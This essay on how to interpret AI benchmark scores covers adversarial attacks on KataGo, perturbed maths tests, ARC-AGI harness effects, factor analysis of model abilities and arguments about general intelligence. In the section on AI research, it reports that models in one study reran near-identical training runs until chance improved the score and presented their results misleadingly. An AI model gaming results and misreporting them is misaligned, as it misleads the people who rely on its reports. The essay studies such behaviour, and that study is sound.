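This is better evidence for the sceptics than the calculator, because the networks learned these methods rather than having them built in. They got excellent scores and still lacked the general rule.

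This failure isn't evidence that transformers *can't* learn such rules, though. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced much of it to how Vafa and colleagues had set up the problem. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own arbitrary symbol, so the network had to learn from scratch which positions were close together, and it never learned this very well.

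Liu and colleagues gave their networks ordinary coordinates instead, and varied how many past positions each network could use. With 100 positions, a network represented the ellipse almost perfectly but the force less well. With only the last two, it represented the force almost perfectly (an R² of about 0.999) but the ellipse less well. Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse, but they are enough for Newton's method if they are close together in time.

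The researchers had to know what they were looking for, and they showed only that the force could be read off from the network's internal activity, not that the network could apply it to new problems. But they found that networks given more positions predicted orbits more accurately, so choosing the network with the best score would have meant choosing one that used Kepler's method rather than Newton's.

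### A weak player that beats superhuman Go programs

KataGo is a Go program that learned largely by playing against itself, like AlphaGo Zero, and is much stronger than any person. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent that researchers trained specifically to beat KataGo. A competent human can easily beat this opponent, but it wins against KataGo by exploiting a blind spot.

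In Go, you capture a group of connected stones by filling all the empty points next to it. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo behaves as though the ring were safe until it's too late to save it. The attack worked even when KataGo examined up to 10 million positions per move, thousands of times as many as AlphaGo Zero. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned the attack and beat several superhuman programs without help from a computer.

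KataGo's developer then trained it on positions from such attacks. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), this helped but didn't fix the problem. Researchers retrained the attacker, and it won 65% of its games against the repaired program. After another round of repairs, a further attacker still won 56% while KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. A human can easily handle all the positions involved.

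KataGo's rating was accurate in that it would beat any professional who played normally. But a rating only measures results against the opponents a program has met, and almost nobody who is trying to play well builds these rings. A person who understood why groups of stones live and die would recognise the danger in a ring too, so KataGo seems to have learned something less general that nearly always gives the same answer as that understanding.

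### The smaller kiwis

For language models, the best-known test of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by researchers at Apple, which changed the names and numbers in word problems from GSM8K. Scores tended to fall when the numbers changed, even though the problems required the same reasoning.

The researchers also added irrelevant remarks to the maths problems. In an example that the Yale Review retells, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis (44 + 58 + 88), but some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Remarks like this cut the models' accuracy by up to 65%.

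That was a fair criticism of the models of 2024. By 2026, awkward numbers gave the best models little trouble, as their results on Mohsenvand's arithmetic test showed. Models have also gone far beyond school mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) mentions the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude.

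Proving a theorem doesn't directly test whether an irrelevant remark can mislead a model. But these models are so much stronger that the old scores are almost no evidence of what they can do, and any claim that the weakness has survived needs a new test on the altered problems.

### When the test is at fault

In June 2025, Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. One of its puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten.

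The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles were large enough. They even wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached that size. Many readers concluded that the models had never really been reasoning.

A reply called *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, by Alex Lawsen and the AI model Claude Opus, blamed the test. The models had to list every move in at most 64,000 tokens. Solving the puzzle with 13 disks takes 8,191 moves, or about 82,000 tokens if each move takes about ten, so no model could have passed however well it understood the puzzle. Another puzzle, ferrying pairs of people across a river in a boat that holds three, has no solution with six or more pairs, but the researchers had counted the models' answers as failures. When Lawsen asked for a short program to print the moves for 15 disks, the models did well.

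A long list of moves is also a harsh test of reliability. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will complete all 1,023 moves of the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi only about 36% of the time. Most people would make a mistake too, and that wouldn't show that they didn't understand the rules.

Still, the reply explains only part of the collapse, and Lawsen later said that it had started as a joke and contained mistakes. The models' accuracy began to fall on puzzles whose solutions fit easily within the limit. One model could reliably solve the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed to get three pairs across the river, which is possible in 11. Programs for the Tower of Hanoi are in many textbooks, so a model could write one from memory. The models of 2025 probably did have a weakness on less familiar puzzles, but the reported fall to zero accuracy made it look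 much worse than it was.

### Tests of learning something new

Chollet's ARC-AGI tests are meant to measure how well a system picks up new tasks. In the first version, the system is given a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other, then apply it to a new grid. The second version has harder puzzles of the same kind, which untrained people can still solve. The third, released in March 2026, consists of small games with no instructions, so the system has to explore, work out the goal and reach it.

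| Version | An earlier top score | Top score by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | about 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 37.6% (Claude Opus 4.5, December 2025) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.37% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, March 2026) | 100%, or 81.2% with the standard set-up |

The recent scores are from *Results*, ARC Prize's official list, except for the 81.2%, which Faisal reports for Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra achieved the 100% score, and it scored 70.3% with the standard set-up.

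Scores on the third version are easy to misread. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that they depend on how many actions a system takes:

score for a level = (human's actions ÷ system's actions)², up to a maximum of 1

The human baseline is the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. If that person needs 10 actions and a model needs 20, the model scores 25%. If the model needs 100, it scores 1%, even though it finished the level. So a model that scored below 1% in March might still have finished some levels. People can solve all the games, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public ones.

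A score also depends on how the test is set up. After GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July 2026, OpenAI looked into why and found that the software connecting the model to the games, known as a *harness*, deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record got too long. When OpenAI changed the harness to keep the reasoning and summarise old moves, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

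OpenAI obviously wanted a higher score, but its complaint was reasonable. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general-purpose settings available to every customer but rules out harnesses that contain knowledge about the benchmark. Later tests by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, found the same kind of gap. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model keep notes, and 99.9% with one that also preserves its reasoning.

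The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises comparisons of GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores came from different harnesses. With the standard harness for both, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still an enormous gain for two months.

A harness can also inflate a score. Researchers wrote one by hand for a game they knew, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game when using it. The same model scored 0% on an unfamiliar game with the same harness. The general ability behind the first score came mostly from the researchers, just as the intelligence behind a calculator comes from its engineer.

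GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels in games that came with no instructions. A system that only looked up stored answers couldn't do that. The result is strong evidence that the best models can now learn small, unfamiliar games efficiently, which no calculator can do.

A high score is weaker evidence that the systems can learn *anything* efficiently, because developers have known the format since March and could have trained their models on similar games. Narrow skill can also raise scores on the older versions. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, got 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Such a small model can't have much general knowledge, so being good at that kind of puzzle is apparently enough to score about a third. The foundation plans to release a fourth version in early 2027, with tasks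 that require inventing new ideas.

### How to check a score

A good first check for an overstated score is to change the parts of a question that shouldn't matter, such as the names, the numbers or the order of the answers. If the score falls, the system was probably relying on one of them. People should get the altered questions too, because some changes make a problem harder for everyone. Changing the test conditions can also show that a score understates what a system can do. If a model fails at a puzzle but succeeds when it can keep notes or write a program, the set-up was partly responsible for the failure.

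The next check is to test the system on questions further from its training material, ideally unpublished ones. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, nearly four times the previous record. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares this with its results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, where it improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Opus 5 worked out the rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though the test can't show what Anthropic used. One unusual game is weak evidence, but without the private test nobody would have had reason to suspect that the improvement was uneven.

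How the system got its answers also matters. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) brings up Clever Hans, a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do mathematics. Hans tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof and was usually right. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans could answer only when he could see someone who knew the answer. People tensed as he tapped and relaxed slightly when he reached the right number, and Hans stopped when they relaxed. More sums, even harder ones, would not have exposed this as long as the questioner knew the answers.

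With machines, researchers can examine a neural network's internal activity, as Liu and colleagues did, or fit a formula to its answers, as Vafa and colleagues did. They can also read what a model writes while it works. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize wrote a correct strategy for each public game and had AI coding agents compare it with the models' recorded reasoning to find where the models had gone wrong. But written reasoning isn't always a reliable guide. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, gave a mistaken account of how it did addition.

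## Do an AI system's abilities rise together?

An accurate test score covers only what the test measures, but it can be a clue to a system's other abilities if those abilities tend to rise together. If models that do well at mathematics nearly always do well at law, a high mathematics score is a reason to expect good answers about law, even if nobody knows why. Psychologists have asked the same question about people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on others.

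### Turning many scores into one

Suppose four language models take three tests, with these invented scores:

| Model | Arithmetic | Coding | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| B | 40 | 30 | 50 |
| C | 60 | 70 | 50 |
| D | 80 | 70 | 90 |

A correlation of 1 means that scores on two tests rise together along a straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Here the correlation is 0.89 between arithmetic and coding, 0.95 between arithmetic and law, and 0.71 between coding and law.

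Factor analysis is a family of methods for testing whether a few underlying quantities could account for correlations like these. Most studies of AI use a closely related method called principal component analysis. It rescales the scores so that every test has the same average and spread, then finds the weighted sum that varies most from model to model, called the first component. In the table, the three weights are nearly equal, so the first component is close to an ordinary average.

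The share of variance explained is how much of the spread in all the scores you can reproduce from that one number. It is 90% here, compared with about a third for three unrelated tests and 100% for three perfectly correlated ones. The other 10% comes from a contrast between coding and law, since B is better at law and C is better at coding.

If *K* tests all have the same correlation *r* with each other, the share is

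share = (1 + (*K* − 1) × *r*) ÷ *K*

The average correlation in the table is 0.85, so this comes to (1 + 2 × 0.85) ÷ 3, or 90%.

If we add a calculator that scores 100 for arithmetic and 0 for coding and law, the correlation between arithmetic and coding falls from 0.89 to −0.11, and the one between arithmetic and law falls from 0.95 to 0.09. So a factor describes a particular group of systems. You can use it to predict a new language model's law score from its arithmetic score, but not a calculator's.

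### One factor explains most of the differences

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, analysed the scores of 77 language models on eight benchmarks, which tested abilities including general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and truthfulness. The first principal component, roughly an average of all the scores, explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%. Using such components and data only from models weaker than GPT-3.5, Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would do at agent tasks, in which a model takes many steps towards a goal.

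The research group Epoch AI goes further and gives each model a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which places models and benchmarks on one scale. The score that a model should get on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*s*(*c* − *d*)))

Here *c* is the model's capability, *d* is the benchmark's difficulty and *s* is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model should score 50% when its capability equals the difficulty, and 88% when *s*(*c* − *d*) is 2.

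This formula assumes a single scale, so the index can't prove that one exists. But if models had many unrelated abilities, the predicted scores would often be badly wrong. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that they match the real scores very well. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings of models on different benchmarks. Correlations were nearly as high between benchmarks in different subjects as between those in the same subject. With a correlation of 0.73, a model one standard deviation above average on one test should be about 0.73 standard deviations above average on another, but the first test leaves roughly half the variation in the second unexplained.

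In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) explicitly makes the comparison with Spearman's work and cites a larger study by Ilić and Gignac.

| Who took the tests | Share explained by the first component |
|---|---|
| 19 language models, five benchmarks (Krakauer) | 90% |
| 77 language models, eight benchmarks (Ruan and colleagues) | nearly 80% |
| 591 language models, 12 benchmarks (Ilić and Gignac) | about 66% |
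| Language models on the benchmarks in Epoch's index (Epoch AI) | about 50% |
| People taking intelligence tests | typically 40–60% |

The choice of benchmarks probably explains some of the differences. Two of Krakauer's five are mathematics tests, whose scores you would expect to correlate, while Epoch's collection includes tests of watching videos, operating a computer and playing games.

### What produces the common factor?

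In a primary school, children with bigger feet tend to be better readers because they are older, but teaching a child to read won't make her feet grow. Language models differ widely in size, training material and release date, and a newer, bigger model is usually better at nearly everything. Ruan and colleagues found that within each family of models, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. The correlation between skills therefore doesn't show that improving one improves the others.

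Krakauer tried to remove the effect of release date by fitting a trend line to each benchmark and analysing only how far each model was above or below it. The share explained by the first component fell from 90% to 77%. So progress over time isn't the whole explanation, but models released in the same month can still differ in size and in the quality of their training data.

In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a common factor can arise without a common cause of this kind, from overlaps between tests. Suppose people have 100 small, independent abilities, and each test uses a random 50 of them. Two tests will share about 25, so their scores will have a correlation of about 0.5. With five such tests, the first component will explain (1 + 4 × 0.5) ÷ 5 = 60% of the variance, which is at the top of the usual range for people. There is no general ability in this example, and the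 scores correlate because the tests share many of what Thorndike and Woodworth called identical elements.

Krakauer thinks the common factor among language models is weakening as developers specialise. The factor explained 92% of the variance on four benchmarks in models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% in models from September 2024 onwards. But the later group had only four models, and the best models were already close to full marks on some benchmarks, which leaves little room for scores to rise together.

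He also subtracted the common factor from the scores on five benchmarks and found that the remainders were mostly negatively correlated, with an average correlation of −0.24. He takes this as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor, but the subtraction alone would produce an average of about −0.25. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights in the factor, so each model's remainders must add up to about zero, and a model that is above expectation on one test must be below it on others.

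Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would both produce a strong common factor. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers do all of it because customers want models that can do everything. Success at one task would predict success at others in both worlds, but in the contingent world, training one ability wouldn't improve another.

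Epoch AI found a little evidence for the contingent world in the second component, which was only borderline significant. Models that scored highly on it were good at agent tasks and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five models were all versions of Claude, so Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness". Anthropic seems to have concentrated on programming agents, apparently without making its models outstanding at mathematics.

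The training experiments suggest that an AI system's abilities rise together only in part, since Cheng and colleagues' models improved at some subjects they had not practised but not much at others.

Researchers can investigate further by testing models on something that developers are unlikely to have trained them for. Epoch AI had Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 play the tabletop game Earthborne Rangers up to 30 times, gave them the rulebook and encouraged them to take notes. An expert human scored 20 out of 21. The models were among the best available at most things, but they scored far lower and showed very little sign of improving with practice.

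Newer models are much better at some games. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in spring 2026 the best models could barely beat Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, but by October they won more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. We can't tell from this whether the newer models would also learn Earthborne Rangers.

### Rising together from different levels

A model can be much better at some things than others even when test scores share a strong common factor. Suppose three models score 80, 85 and 90 at mathematics and 10, 15 and 20 at memory. The correlation is 1 and one component explains all the variance, yet every model is far better at mathematics than at memory. The analysis removes this gap by first adjusting the scores so that every test has the same average. A test on which every model scores zero drops out of the analysis, since there are no differences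 to explain.

*A Definition of AGI* divides human cognitive ability into ten areas, each worth 10% of a total score. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories. GPT-4 also scored zero for storing memories, so comparing the two models with each other, rather than with people, would have missed this weakness.

More recent models still have uneven abilities. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (2026), from researchers at Google, notes that models have improved rapidly at complex work such as writing and programming but still fail at some tasks that most people find fairly simple.

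### Mathematics and AI research in late 2026

In late 2026, the clearest gap in AI systems' abilities is between mathematics and some parts of AI research. Faisal notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that Levent Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and thezvi's blog post *AI #190* mentions that OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of mathematics problems at once. If mathematical ability reliably predicted other abilities, you might expect such systems to find an ordinary machine learning research project easy.

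In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this with the questions behind two unpublished research papers. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 worth of model use and access to powerful computers, then asked the researchers who wrote the unpublished papers to review the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

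Both agents spent less than half the money, so they weren't short of resources. They gave up on their most ambitious aims within ten hours. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same failures occurred. Two papers is a small sample, and the human reviewers knew that an AI had written them, but they didn't consider either rejection a close decision.

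In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI's Owen and Bye (2026) gave models the measurable goal of inventing a training method as good as a recent human one, in which a model learns from its own past mistakes. The models hadn't seen the paper that introduced the human method. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after the researchers allowed for its slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's method didn't help at all. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and both presented their results misleadingly.

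Newer models' training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reconstructing the human method, but didn't match the original result. Coming up with the idea is therefore only part of the difficulty.

Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, reports a much better result. A model designs experiments on a fixed research problem and interprets the results, while a separate AI agent writes the code. The score is based on how much computing power the model needs to match the best human attempt, and a model that needs half as much as the human scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 across eight tasks, each attempted by at least two experts. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but even its lower end is above the human level of 1.

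Some of the difference must come from the models, since Opus 5.5 is newer than any that Kirgis and colleagues tested. But the tasks also differ. TasteVal provides the problem and a way to score progress on it, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves what evidence would answer the question and when to abandon an approach.

Models do seem worse at that kind of judgement. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers and 50% for guessing.

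The gap probably exists because reinforcement learning needs some way to tell success from failure. A computer can check a formal proof in minutes, but an expert may need days to judge whether a research paper is any good. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures sped up around 2024, but warned that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

Ease of checking doesn't explain all the differences between tasks, though. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's research tasks without help. It puts their success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. Code is usually easier to test than prose, yet TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives a success rate of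 69% for communication tasks. The coding tasks may have been harder.

These abilities are improving even where they're weak. Between March and October 2026, the agents' success rate at OpenAI rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are getting harder to measure. So abilities rise together to a large extent, but at any given time a model may be far ahead of people at one thing and behind them at another.

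### Is human intelligence general?

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, called the idea of general intelligence "complete BS". He then co-wrote a fuller version of the argument, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which claims that people are specialists. We call Magnus Carlsen a brilliant chess player because we compare him with other people, but an ordinary computer can beat him easily. On this view, evolution made us good at the tasks that mattered for survival, and we seem general only because we rarely think about the tasks we can't do.

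They propose to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning a system that could learn to outdo people at anything important we do, and could also learn to do useful things we can't. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new tasks, much as Chollet would.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Nobody thinks people are good at every possible task, but Hassabis argued that the brain is general in the way a Turing machine is, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

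Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have unlimited time or memory, and that within real limits we can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This is a good reply to the comparison with Turing machines. Turing's clerk could also carry out any computation with enough paper and time, but we can't infer from that what he could do in a limited time.

But their point doesn't make human abilities narrow in the ordinary sense. People can learn to cook, argue a case in court and repair a boiler, and nobody would ever want to solve most of the "possible problems" that we can't handle. Their proposal is also very broad, because a system that can learn anything important would have a general ability to acquire skills, even if those skills turned out to be specialised.

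### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published for optimisation methods in 1997. Under its counterpart for learning, no prediction method beats any other on average across every possible world.

For example, suppose you have seen the sequence 0, 0, 0 and have to predict the next two digits. There are four possibilities:

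| What comes next | Correct if you predict 0, 0 | Correct if you predict 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

If you give every possible continuation of a sequence equal weight, expecting its pattern to continue is no better on average than expecting it to stop. This is also true for longer sequences and cleverer methods.

The real world doesn't give all possible sequences equal weight. Almost all of them are patternless. For instance, fewer than one in 2⁹⁹ of the sequences of 1,000 binary digits can be produced by a program of 900 digits or fewer. The things people want to predict, such as planetary orbits, prices and the next word in a sentence, have far more structure. A method that looks for simple patterns can do well on all of these and do worse only in worlds of random noise, which are unlike ours.

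The theorem shows that no single method is best for every problem, and Goldfeder and colleagues use it against definitions of AGI that include everything computable. But it doesn't favour specialists over generalists in our world, because a specialist also does no better than chance when averaged over all possible problems.

Their other argument is that, with a fixed amount of computing power, you can make a system better at one task by not using any on the others. This is often true, and it was Aiken's reason for wanting different machines for science and business. But it depends on the tasks having little in common. If they share many parts, training on all of them may take little more computing power than training on one, and may even produce better results. Epoch AI notes that early language models trained on ordinary web text overtook specialised systems at many language tasks. So whether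 specialising helps depends on the tasks, and a theorem about all possible worlds can't show how much useful tasks overlap.

### Comparing systems without a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel have a different objection to the idea of one general ability. They define general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many environments, and argue that any single scale for measuring it would be arbitrary. You would have to list every kind of task, decide how much each one matters and combine the scores. Someone else could make equally reasonable choices and get a very different ranking.

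Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", with combinations of strengths and weaknesses that we don't see in people. A system that works differently from a brain should fail in different places. For example, an image-recognition program may identify thousands of objects correctly and then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. People tend to conclude that the program never understood anything, since no person would make that mistake. They compare such errors to optical illusions, which fool nearly all of us without showing that we lack general intelligence.

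Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that a single scale loses a lot of information only to the extent that abilities are weakly correlated. The factor studies therefore need not count against them, even though one number summarises the differences between language models quite well. Language models have similar designs and read much of the same text, so their abilities correlate strongly. Nobody has found such a correlation across language models, people, octopuses and calculators taken together, and the invented table suggests that one unusual system can easily destroy it.

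Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that one success or one blunder doesn't settle how broad a system's abilities are. But if a new language model does extremely well on one benchmark, it will probably do well on many others, because that was true of earlier models. We should be more cautious about drawing this conclusion for a new kind of system, or for tasks unlike the ones in the benchmarks.

We can say that one system is more capable than another without a single scale. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, have answered the objection that we need one by saying that being better at thousands of different things is enough for a comparison. If one system is better at every task, its overall score is higher however you weight the tasks.

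Even with exceptions, the weights may not matter much. Suppose system A scores 90 on each of 99 tasks and 10 on one more, while system B scores 40 on the 99 and 60 on the last. If the last task has a share *w* of the total weight, A's lead is

50 × (1 − *w*) − 50 × *w* = 50 × (1 − 2*w*)

So A is ahead unless that one task counts for at least half of the total. People are ahead of calculators in this sense, because you would rank the calculator higher only if you cared about almost nothing except arithmetic. Comparing people with the best language models of late 2026 is harder. Someone who wants a theorem proved may reasonably rank the model higher, while someone who wants an open-ended research project finished without supervision may still prefer the person.
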